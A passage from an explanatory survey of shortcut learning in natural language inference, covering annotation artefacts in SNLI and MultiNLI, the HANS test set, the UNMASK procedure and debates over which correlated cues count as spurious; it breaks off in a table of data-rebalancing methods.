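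One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the entailed hypothesis, the worker dropped the details and wrote that there are at least three people on the dock. For the neutral one, the worker added a purpose, writing that the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family. For the contradiction, the worker used "not" and wrote that the woman is not taking money for any of her sticks.

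These tricks leave patterns in the data that researchers call *annotation artefacts*. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" suggest entailment, "because" and adjectives such as "popular" suggest neutral, and negation words suggest contradiction. In SNLI, "cat" also suggests contradiction, probably because many premises describe photographs of dogs. Length is another cue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral. Some of these patterns may come from the annotators' instructions, in which the sample premise was about two dogs running through a field and the sample entailment mentioned animals outdoors.

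These cues don't make any individual label wrong. The sentence about not taking money does contradict its premise, and the problem is that such sentences are so common among the contradictions. Each cue is also fairly rare, and even the five words most typical of contradictions in MultiNLI each appear in fewer than 8% of them. A model that relies on artefacts therefore has to combine many small cues, whereas in Waterbirds the background alone is enough.

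### Guessing the label from the hypothesis alone

To measure how well the artefacts predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. If the hypotheses had no artefacts, the classifier should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. Its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI.

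Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a recurrent network on ten datasets. On six of them, the network did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains were on SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%) and MultiNLI (55.5% against 35.5%), the only two datasets in which people had written the hypotheses. Such cues also occurred in a dataset that software had generated from linguistic annotations, where the network scored 86.6% against 65.4% and beat the best published model that saw both sentences.

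Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the cues either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also predict labels using only the hypotheses written by large language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models share writing patterns that differ from the crowd workers'.

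Negation seems to be the clearest of these cues. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model had an average confidence of 0.84 for contradictions, 0.62 for neutral pairs and 0.58 for entailments. Its top features for contradictions were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

These experiments show that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a model that reads both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. They tested three NLI models that read both sentences. The best scored 87.6% on the easy MultiNLI pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones.

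They conclude that the models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap fits this, but some of the hard pairs may be difficult for other reasons, such as subtle wording or a doubtful label. The models must also have learned something from the premises, because a model that had learned only what the hypothesis-only classifier had would score 0% on the hard pairs.

### Word overlap and HANS

Other cues depend on both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the rest. Workers probably wrote many entailments by deleting words from the premise. A model trained on such data could learn to answer "entailment" whenever all the words in the hypothesis appear in the premise.

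McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built the test set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to detect three versions of this shortcut. A model using the *lexical overlap* heuristic predicts that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The *subsequence* heuristic limits this prediction to hypotheses that are an unbroken run of words from the premise, and the *constituent* heuristic limits it further to runs that form a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. Because the heuristics are nested, the counts in the table overlap.

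| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis that it wrongly accepts | MultiNLI pairs that support it | MultiNLI pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

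In the lexical overlap example, the words match, but the hypothesis reverses who paid whom. In the subsequence example, the premise contains "the actor danced" word for word, but it states that the doctor danced. In the constituent example, the premise contains "the artist slept" as a complete clause, but only as a condition.

The subsequence and constituent heuristics give the right answer for about 95% of the MultiNLI pairs they apply to, almost exactly how often the background predicts the right label in Waterbirds. Models may also learn less from the counterexamples than one would expect from their number. In 133 of the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning another shortcut, that a missing negation means contradiction.

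HANS contains 30,000 pairs, generated from 30 templates. In half of them the premise entails the hypothesis, so the heuristics give the right answer, and in the other half they give the wrong one. The test does not distinguish contradiction from neutral, so random guessing would score 50%. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and three older models on MultiNLI. BERT got 84% on MultiNLI's own test set, and these scores on HANS:

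| Pairs that test | BERT, heuristic right | BERT, heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The older models did no better overall, and two of them scored 3% or less wherever the heuristics gave the wrong answer. BERT correctly rejected half of the hypotheses that the premise stated only conditionally, using a word such as "if" or "unless", but none of those that swapped the premise's subject and object, as when "The doctor saw the lawyer" became "The lawyer saw the doctor".

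HANS is good evidence of both the failure and its cause. In the swapped pairs, the meaning changes but the set of words and BERT's answer stay the same. People do not make such errors. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI, with 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well when the heuristics gave the right answer (75%) and when they gave the wrong one (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

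McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data, because other research had shown that this version of BERT can tell subjects from objects in tests of grammar. To check, they added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to MultiNLI and retrained the models. BERT then kept about the same MultiNLI accuracy (84.4% against 84.1%) and scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, so its architecture was able to learn the distinctions.

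Since BERT might have memorised the templates, they repeated the experiment with some templates left out. BERT handled "probably" and "certainly" fairly well without having seen those templates. But when the only passive sentences in the added pairs had the answer "non-entailment", BERT apparently replaced one shortcut with another and got every entailed passive wrong, although it had got them all right before the extra training.

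### Learning from the exceptions

Later models did better on HANS without any such additions. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, compared BERT with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pre-trained on ten times as much text. All the models in this table were fine-tuned on MultiNLI:

| Model | Pre-training text | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
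|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, not pre-trained | none | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-Base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-Large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

The HANS figures average over pairs where the heuristics work and an equal number where they fail, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. If RoBERTa-Large gets nearly all of the first group right, its 77.1% average implies that it gets only a little more than half of the second group right.

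One explanation might be that pre-training on so much varied text lets a model handle kinds of sentence pair that it never saw in fine-tuning. Tu and colleagues argue instead that it helps the model learn from the few training pairs that contradict the shortcut. They found 727 pairs in MultiNLI in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise but the premise does not entail it. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, perhaps because they matched words differently.)

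To test this, they ranked all the contradictory and neutral pairs in the training set by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise, and removed more and more of them, starting with the highest overlap. Removing the same number of pairs at random left HANS accuracy unchanged, but removing the high-overlap pairs lowered it for every model. With 6.4% of the training data gone, most of the pre-trained models did no better than chance, like the model without pre-training. RoBERTa-Large did slightly better than the others.

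The comparison with random removal makes this strong evidence that pre-trained models need the exceptions. However, 6.4% of the training set is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with complete overlap, so the models must have learned much from pairs in which most but not all of the words matched. Removing so many exceptions also makes word overlap a more reliable cue in the remaining data, so by the log-odds rule even an ideal classifier would give it more weight.

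The scores on the separate parts of HANS are consistent with this. The models did best on the lexical overlap part, and about 85% of the 727 exceptions are of that type. BERT-Base scored 75.8% on lexical overlap, 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part. RoBERTa-Base scored 88.5%, 70.0% and 63.9%.

Models also need longer training to learn from exceptions. BERT-Base's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Tu and colleagues' model reached 62.5% on HANS, compared with an average of 53.8% for McCoy and colleagues' BERT, and Tu and colleagues attribute the difference to longer fine-tuning. The vision transformer in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment showed a similar delay on Waterbirds. Stopping training when average accuracy levels off can therefore make a model look more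 dependent on shortcuts than it would after further training.

Pre-training does not help with every shortcut. Tu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to recognise whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Questions made up of the same words usually mean the same thing, and only 247 training pairs are exceptions. On PAWS, a test set with many pairs that have the same words but different meanings, BERT-Base scored 36.1%, RoBERTa-Large 39.5% and the BERT without pre-training 40.6%.

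The small number of exceptions is probably not the only reason, because they are also harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues trained the models on HANS pairs, accuracy quickly reached 100%, but on PAWS the models had difficulty reaching 90% even with almost 12,000 training examples. HANS sentences are short and come from a few templates, so a gain on HANS may overstate how well a model handles word order in general.

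### Better models on MultiNLI

HANS tests word overlap with artificial sentences. The group-labelled version of MultiNLI instead tests negation, with sentences that people wrote. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned several models on it with standard training:

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, not pre-trained | 59.1% | 26.0% | 33.1 |
| BERT-Base | 82.3% | 66.1% | 16.2 |
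| BERT-Large | 84.6% | 70.6% | 14.0 |
| DeBERTa-Base | 88.9% | 80.4% | 8.5 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 90.2% | 81.2% | 9.0 |

Pre-training made the largest difference, as it did for vision transformers on Waterbirds. It raised BERT-Base's worst-group accuracy by 40 points and its average accuracy by 23. Without it, the model did worse on one group than random guessing among the three labels. Switching from BERT to DeBERTa helped more than going from the base to the large size. DeBERTa differs from BERT in architecture and pre-training, so it's unclear from this comparison which was responsible.

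Pre-training seems to work differently on MultiNLI than on Waterbirds, where the pre-trained networks could already recognise the birds. Izmailov and colleagues also applied DFR, which retrains only the last layer, to the pre-trained features before any fine-tuning. With BERT-Base, worst-group accuracy was 37.4%, not much better than guessing, compared with 73.8% when they applied DFR after fine-tuning the whole model on MultiNLI. For DeBERTa-Base the figures were 58.5% and 82.3%. Text pre-training therefore supplies only part of the core feature, and the model has to learn the rest from MultiNLI, which also contains the artefacts. This fits Tu and colleagues' finding that pre-trained models still need exceptions to the shortcut in their training data.

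Yang and colleagues describe BERT-Base as competitive with other text models and better than the newer RoBERTa-Base on many tasks. This does not conflict with the results of Izmailov and colleagues, because Yang and colleagues tested no DeBERTa and no large model, and their comparison used CivilComments, the dataset of toxic comments, not MultiNLI. When they selected models using group labels, the worst-group accuracies after standard training were 66.2% for BERT-Base, 63.1% for RoBERTa-Base, 61.1% for SciBERT (pre-trained on scientific papers), 59.6% for DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and 14.7% for GPT-2.

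In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used one set-up for both tasks and found the same reversal. RoBERTa-Base scored 74.5% on HANS, against about 52% for BERT-Base, but its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was lower, at 55.7% against 59.0%. They conclude that stronger pre-training overcomes the word-overlap shortcut but does not stop a model from associating mentions of identity with toxicity. A model's robustness to one shortcut is therefore a poor predictor of its robustness to another, even when both tasks use text.

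### Finding cues and testing whether models use them

In all of these experiments, researchers had to know which cue to look for. Ravuru and Srivastava developed UNMASK, an automated procedure that searches for cues and then tests whether a trained model depends on them.

It starts with 5,000 MultiNLI pairs, balanced across the three labels. GPT-4o, a large language model, receives small batches of these pairs without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, for example true if the hypothesis contains "never". This produces 625 candidates. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each line of code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. Removing failures and near-duplicates leaves 172 patterns.

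The next step tests whether each pattern predicts a label. The *odds ratio* measures the strength of this association. It is the odds of the label among pairs with the pattern divided by the odds among pairs without it. For example, the published figures imply that, in a balanced sample of 3,000 pairs, negation words would appear in the hypotheses of about 316 of the 1,000 contradictions and 280 of the 2,000 other pairs. The odds of contradiction are then 316/280 = 1.13 with a negation word and 684/1,720 = 0.40 without one, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.8.

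Ravuru and Srivastava required each pattern to have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and to pass a significance test corrected for the large number of patterns tested. The pattern then had to pass again on held-out pairs. They ranked the remaining patterns by odds ratio and by how often they occur with their label and predict it correctly, and kept the top ten.

The last steps test the trained model, starting with pairs in which the cue is present but points to the wrong label. The first check is whether the model chooses that label more often than it does when the cue is absent. Both BERT and RoBERTa did so for all ten cues. But a model might make these errors because of something else that tends to accompany the cue.

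UNMASK therefore has GPT-4o remove the cue with as few changes to the pair as possible while keeping the correct label the same. The code checks that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the label still holds. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again. The trained model then classifies the original and the edited pair. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as used if the probability of the cue's label falls by a statistically significant amount that averages more than three points. They repeated the test with three training runs of each model.

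| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's pairs with the cue | Average fall after removal, in points | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | 15.0 | both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.18 | 38.7% | 13.2 | both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | entailment | 3.08 | 26.2% | 11.4 | both |
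| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | 7.9 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4% | 8.6 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | 11.1 | both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | 6.8 | BERT |
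| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 2.0% | 6.7 | BERT |
| Words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, but negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | 7.4 | neither |

BERT thus used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa six. The procedure found the cues that earlier researchers had found by hand (word overlap, negation and hypothesis length), although none of these was specified in advance. The ten cues are not independent, because three measure word overlap and six involve negation or similar words. When a pair contained several cues, GPT-4o removed them together, so each fall is an upper limit on what a single cue contributes.

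Some of the edits may also have changed the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found that 45 kept their label. The other five were borderline, such as a change from "never" to "rarely" that softens a contradiction. Even a model that understood such a pair perfectly would become less sure that it was a contradiction. If one edit in ten changes the label, this alone could produce a fall of up to ten points, as large as several of those in the table.

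The models may well use the cue in the last row, so the row is weak evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's conclusion that a strong correlation in the data does not mean that a model uses it. The cue is so rare that they had only 27 edited pairs to test it on, and they estimate that a test of this size would detect an effect like the one they measured only about a third of the time. Removing the cue lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation words in general, which had a significant effect with 421 pairs.

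The three cues that only BERT used are better evidence. Both models learned from the same dataset, with the same correlations, and classified the same edited pairs, yet RoBERTa's predictions moved by less than three points. The clearest case is the cue that combines a word such as "there" or "is" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. Across 78 edited pairs, BERT showed a clear effect (p = 0.0025), while RoBERTa showed no sign of one (p = 0.91). Imperfect edits cannot easily explain this difference, since they would have affected both models.

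## Is a negation word the same kind of cue as the background of a photograph?

Every picture in Waterbirds has a background, but most sentence pairs in MultiNLI contain none of the four negation words ("nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing") that Sagawa and colleagues used to define its groups. Izmailov and colleagues list the resulting group sizes in the training set:

| Label | With a negation word | Without one | Share with one |
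|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 11,158 | 57,498 | 16.3% |
| Entailment | 1,521 | 67,376 | 2.2% |
| Neutral | 1,992 | 66,630 | 2.9% |
| All pairs | 14,671 | 191,504 | 7.1% |

A negation word is a good clue when it appears, since 11,158 of the 14,671 pairs that contain one (76%) are contradictions. But 84% of contradictions have no such word. A classifier that used only this cue would label pairs with a negation word "contradiction" and the rest "entailment", their most common label. It would be right for 11,158 + 67,376 = 78,534 of the 206,175 pairs, or 38%, against 33% for giving every pair the same label. On Waterbirds, using only the background gives 95% accuracy, against 77% for always answering "landbird".

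The cue in CivilComments is common but weak. Of the 108,121 comments that mention an identity, 17,784 (16.4%) are toxic, compared with 12,731 of the 160,917 others (7.9%). Comments with a mention are about twice as likely to be toxic, but most are still non-toxic, so a classifier that used only this cue would label every comment non-toxic.

CelebA suggests that the text cues could do much harm even if they are as weak as these figures imply. Only 24% of the women and 2% of the men in its training set are blond, so gender alone would never justify the answer "blond" either, yet CelebA has the lowest worst-group accuracy of the four benchmarks. A cue that cannot determine the answer alone can still change it when the model is unsure of the core feature or when one label is much more common.

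The log-odds from the two-cue example allow a fairer comparison. In that example, both the background and the larger number of landbirds pushed a waterbird on land towards the wrong label. For an entailment with a negation word, the strongest competitor is "contradiction". Negation words are 7.4 times as common among contradictions as among entailments, so the cue favours the wrong label by ln 7.4 = 2.00. This table gives the same calculation for the smallest group in each dataset, with the worst-group accuracies that Izmailov and colleagues got from standard training:

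| Smallest group | Wrong label | Push from the cue | Push from label frequencies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | landbird | 2.94 | 1.20 | 69% |
| Blond men | not blond | 2.13 | 1.74 | 44% |
| Entailment with negation | contradiction | 2.00 | 0.00 | 68% |
| Toxic without a mention | non-toxic | 0.40 | 2.06 | 61% |

When a negation word is present, it misleads almost as strongly as gender does for blond men. But it affects far fewer examples, and label frequencies do not add to its effect because the three labels are equally common. In CivilComments, most of the push comes from the rarity of toxic comments and little from the identity cue, so low accuracy on its worst group is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the same accuracy would be on Waterbirds. The pushes do not predict the accuracies, partly because they leave out how well each model detects the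 core feature.

The counts also depend on the word list. Izmailov and colleagues give an example of a contradiction "without negation" whose hypothesis says a man "didn't move". Ravuru and Srivastava used a longer list that includes "not" and contractions such as "didn't". It matched about twice as many contradictions, but only 53% of all the pairs it matched were contradictions. The benchmark therefore tests how a model handles four particular words, and the groups supposedly without negation contain many negated sentences.

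### Four types of shift

Yang and colleagues classify datasets by how the training data differ from the test data. They start from the same version of Bayes' rule as the two-cue example, with y for the label, "core" for the core feature and a for an *attribute*, such as a background or the presence of a negation word:

P(y ∣ x) = [P(core ∣ y) / P(core)] × [P(a ∣ y, core) / P(a ∣ core)] × P(y)

They assume that the first factor stays the same between training and test. The second can change in three ways and the third in one, which gives four types of shift:

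| Type of shift | Formula for the training data | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | P(a ∣ y, core) ≫ P(a ∣ core) | An attribute is much more common with one label than in general |
| Attribute imbalance | P(a ∣ y, core) ≫ P(a′ ∣ y, core) | One attribute value is much more common than another among examples with the same label |
| Class imbalance | P(y) ≫ P(y′) | One label is much more common than another |
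| Attribute generalisation | P(a ∣ y, core) = 0 for some a | An attribute value in the test data never occurs in training |

In the first three types, the two sides are equal in the test data. Waterbirds has all three. Water is behind 95% of the waterbirds but only 26% of all birds, which is a spurious correlation. Land backgrounds outnumber water backgrounds, which is attribute imbalance, and landbirds outnumber waterbirds, which is class imbalance. Yang and colleagues find spurious correlation and class imbalance in CelebA, and attribute and class imbalance in CivilComments. They class MultiNLI as attribute imbalance alone. On this view, models do badly on entailments with negation because they see few sentences with negation, not because negation predicts contradiction.

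This seems to contradict the usual description of MultiNLI largely because the two rely on different measures of correlation. Yang and colleagues use normalised mutual information, 2 I(A;Y) / (H(A) + H(Y)). I(A;Y) is the information the attribute gives about the label, and H(A) and H(Y) measure how varied the attribute and the label are. The result is 0 if the attribute and label are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. It is 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA, 0.04 for MultiNLI and 0.02 for CivilComments.

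A rare cue scores low on this measure however reliable it is. If every MultiNLI pair with one of the four negation words were a contradiction, the score would still be only about 0.12, roughly the same as CelebA's. Yang and colleagues also report Cramér's V, on which CelebA and MultiNLI are much closer, at 0.31 and 0.25, while Waterbirds scores 0.87. The formula for spurious correlation even ranks MultiNLI above CelebA if one leaves out the core feature. Negation words are 2.3 times as common among contradictions as in all pairs, while women are only 1.6 times as common among blond people as in all photographs. MultiNLI therefore has a real correlation between cue and label, but it affects few examples.

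Yang and colleagues studied 12 datasets, three of which consist of text. The four that they class as having a spurious correlation are all image datasets. A difference between the image and text results, in the size of the failure or in how much a fix helps, may therefore reflect the type of shift rather than the modality.

Like MultiNLI, the study's MIMIC-CXR dataset, a collection of chest X-rays grouped by patients' race and gender, has only attribute imbalance. Standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.4% on MultiNLI and 68.6% on MIMIC-CXR. The similarity fits the idea that the type of shift matters more than the modality, but it could easily be a coincidence, since the X-ray task has two labels instead of three and differs in almost every other way.

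### Cues to ignore and cues to use

How often a cue occurs with a label cannot show whether the cue helps determine that label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers have used "spurious" for two kinds of cue that models should treat in opposite ways: cues that are irrelevant to the label, and cues that are necessary to it but not sufficient, because their effect depends on the rest of the text.

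They define the difference by asking what would happen to the correct label if someone changed the cue. The *probability of necessity* concerns an example that has the cue x and the label y. It is the probability that the label would change if something else replaced the cue:

PN = P( label without x ≠ y ∣ x present, label = y, rest of the text )

The *probability of sufficiency* concerns an example that lacks the cue and has a different label. It is the probability that adding the cue would produce y:

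PS = P( label with x = y ∣ x absent, label ≠ y, rest of the text )

Joshi and colleagues average a cue's probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) separately over the texts in which the cue might occur. They call 1 − PS the cue's spuriousness. An irrelevant cue has low PN and low PS, and a necessary spurious cue has high PN and low PS.

Their example of an irrelevant cue is a director's name in a film review. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive with any other name, and adding Spielberg's name to a negative review does not make it positive, so both probabilities are zero. The same is true of the background in Waterbirds. A duck pasted onto a forest is still a waterbird, and a good classifier should give the same answer as it would if the background were water.

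Their negation example pairs the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" with the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", and the label is contradiction. With "not" blanked out, a reader could not tell the correct label, since the missing word might be "not" or "surely". If nine out of ten words that fit the gap removed the contradiction, PN for this pair would be 0.9.

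Adding "not" to a hypothesis is insufficient to make it contradict its premise. An entailed hypothesis usually becomes a contradiction, but a neutral one stays neutral, because a premise that leaves a claim open also leaves its denial open. About half of the non-contradictions in MultiNLI are neutral, so the PS of "not" is at most about one half.

A label other than contradiction can also depend on a negation word. Izmailov and colleagues print a MultiNLI entailment in which the premise says that a lawyer did not know something and the hypothesis says that the lawyer "had no idea". Changing "no" to "an" would make the hypothesis contradict the premise, so a model that ignored the word could not tell the two versions apart. The shortcut is to answer "contradiction" because a negation word is present, without checking what it negates.

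Izmailov and colleagues write that they want models to ignore the spurious attribute in all four benchmarks, including MultiNLI. Taken literally, this is the wrong goal for negation words, because a model needs them to work out what a sentence means. The model should still ignore the fact that 76% of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions.

Necessity depends on the context. If the premise describes a happy woman and the hypothesis has her angrily remarking that something will not work, "angrily" is enough for a contradiction, with or without "not". The formal definition of sufficiency can also count an unreliable cue as not spurious. In one of the artificial tasks that Joshi and colleagues use, the label is 1 if either the first two symbols match or the symbol 2 appears, but not both. Adding a 2 always flips the label, so it turns every 0 into a 1 and PS is 1. By the definition,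 the cue is not spurious at all, yet a model that always answered 1 on seeing a 2 would often be wrong. The distinction between irrelevant and necessary cues still holds, but the spuriousness score is less reliable.

### What this means for tests and training

A photograph's background doesn't affect the correct label, so researchers can test for a shortcut by swapping the background, as Ghosal and colleagues did with their pairs of bird pictures. Any change in the model's answer is a mistake. If the answer changes when "not" is swapped for "also", that isn't evidence of a shortcut, because the correct answer probably changes too. Researchers can instead keep the negation word and change other text so that the label differs, but the new text may be difficult in itself.

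Joshi and colleagues show how much this matters for word overlap, which they also regard as necessary. Replacing a shared word in an entailed hypothesis usually breaks the entailment, unless the new word is a synonym. They compared HANS with ordinary MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also appear in the premise. On pairs that are not entailments, their models scored:

| Model | HANS | MultiNLI pairs with high overlap |
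|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

To do well on HANS, a model must understand passives and words such as "probably", which are rare in MultiNLI. Some of the failure on HANS may therefore come from unfamiliar constructions rather than from a rule that overlap means entailment. The natural pairs, however, probably understate the problem, because they may contain other cues to the right answer.

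UNMASK avoids part of this difficulty because its edits remove the cue but keep the label. This also helps to explain an apparent disagreement, in which Ravuru and Srivastava call negation logically independent of the NLI label and Joshi and colleagues call it necessary. The meaning of a negation is necessary, but not the particular word that expresses it. Joshi and colleagues imagine replacing "not" with a random word that fits, which changes the meaning, so a model that understands both sentences should change its answer. UNMASK might replace "did not succeed" with "failed", which keeps the meaning, so the model should keep its answer.

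Removing the two kinds of cue from a trained model's representations also has different effects. Joshi and colleagues planted an irrelevant cue in MultiNLI by adding "!!" to the end of some hypotheses, mostly neutral ones. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on subsets in which either "!!" or word overlap was independent of the label. They repeatedly found the direction in the model's internal representations of the sentence pairs that best predicted the cue, and removed it. Removing information about "!!" had little effect on accuracy, but removing most of the information about overlap, which took about 300 rounds, sharply reduced accuracy on non-entailment pairs with high overlap.

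This supports the claim that models need the information in a necessary cue. The comparison is imperfect, though, because "!!" is a single planted token, while overlap depends on nearly every word in both sentences. Removing the overlap may also have removed other useful information.

In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained the model only on pairs with high overlap, with all three labels equally common, and tested it on pairs with low overlap. It did badly, especially on entailments, although overlap did not predict the label in its training data. The same experiment with "!!" instead of overlap showed no large difference. They suggest that the two overlap groups require different knowledge. A model may need to know that "whole week" means "entire week" for a high-overlap pair, and that northern Canada is cold for a low-overlap one. In text, accuracy can therefore remain unequal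 across groups even when a model has no shortcut to rely on, which is much less likely when the groups differ only in an irrelevant background.

### Whether every predictive word is an artefact

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, apply a much stricter standard than Joshi and colleagues. They argue that in language understanding "all simple correlations between input features and output labels are spurious". By this standard, a word is free of artefacts only if every label is equally likely given that word. The negation words in MultiNLI fail, because the pairs containing them are 76% contradictions, 14% neutral and 10% entailments. But "amazing" would also fail if it appeared mostly in positive reviews.

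The standard exists because context can reverse the meaning of any word, and how often this happens varies between datasets. A model that treats "amazing" as positive because people seldom write "not amazing" is ignoring the rest of the sentence, and it will do worse where "not amazing" is more common.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the standard groups harmless correlations with harmful ones. He uses a toy language in which every sentence has a food, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "the pizza was not too greasy". Only the verb phrase and the adjective determine the sentiment. If 40% of sentences praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi, then 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment. This correlation is spurious in the ordinary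 sense, and a model that relied on it would make errors wherever people prefer sushi.

The adjective and the negation are different, because balancing one across the classes can unbalance the other. Suppose that 90% of positive sentences are like "was delicious" and 10% like "wasn't disappointing", while 90% of negative sentences are like "was disappointing" and 10% like "wasn't delicious". Negation is then equally common in both classes and does not predict the class by itself, but words of praise appear in 90% of positive sentences and 10% of negative ones. To make praise equally common in both without changing the positive sentences, 90% of the negative sentences would have to be like "wasn't delicious". Negation would then appear in 90% of negative sentences and only 10% of positive ones.

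The adjective and the negation both become uninformative only if people negate exactly half of the sentences in each class. Even then, changing either one reverses the sentiment. So in this fully balanced language, a word like "delicious" affects the label without predicting it. A word can also predict a label without affecting it, as "pizza" does. A larger grammar adds more balancing conditions, so almost no natural dataset could meet the standard of Gardner and colleagues.

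Eisenstein argues convincingly against calling every such correlation an artefact, but his argument doesn't refute the warning about changing frequencies. He accepts that frequencies are more likely to change between settings than the basic facts of a language are. The 76% figure for negation words is a frequency, produced largely by the habits of crowd workers, and it could easily be different in another dataset even though "no" would mean the same thing there.

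He also points out that we can't use statistics or causal effects to show that negation is more suspicious than an adjective, because in the toy language both affect the label and both usually predict it. Calling one of them spurious requires knowledge of the task.

### Sentiment words as a boundary case

Ravuru and Srivastava tried UNMASK on sentiment classification, where the most predictive words are plainly relevant. They used two datasets, SST-2, which contains short passages from film reviews, and IMDB, which contains full reviews. UNMASK found ten patterns in each dataset, such as the presence of "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful". The average odds ratio was about 5, higher than for negation in MultiNLI. Five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB occurred often enough to test on a trained BERT model.

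The test confirmed none of the 13 patterns as a shortcut. Removing a pattern while keeping the sentiment lowered the probability of the associated label by an average of 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB, compared with 7.9 points for negation words in MultiNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because writers use sentiment words to express the label. If an edit replaces "superb" with other words of praise, a model that recognises praise in general should give the same answer.

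They also say that models have learned to ignore these correlations, which goes too far. When they erased the directions associated with the eight IMDB patterns from BERT's representation, its accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. BERT evidently uses information closely tied to these words, even though it does not depend on any particular one. The result also comes from only one model and one training run. A full IMDB review averages 231 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the remaining text may express the sentiment clearly enough that removing one word would make little difference.

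In toxicity detection, the test can flag relevant words as shortcuts. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava tested a pattern for insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing it lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, compared with 43 to 52 points for patterns containing identity terms, and they counted it as a shortcut. Yet an insult expresses toxicity much as "superb" expresses praise. BERT seems to depend too much on the insulting words, since a human reviewer found that 49 of 50 edited comments had kept their label. But ignoring insults would make a model worse at detecting toxicity, unlike ignoring the mere mention of a religion, which would usually make it better.

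## Do fixes that rebalance training data carry over from images to text?

In the two-cue example, balancing the groups fixed the failure because the background no longer predicted the label. Real training sets contain few minority examples, so methods usually give those examples more influence on training instead. These methods differ in how they choose the examples and in what information about the groups they require.

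| Method | What gets extra weight | Group labels in training | Group labels for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | whichever group currently has the highest loss | yes | usually |
| Group reweighting | small groups, by a fixed amount | yes | usually |
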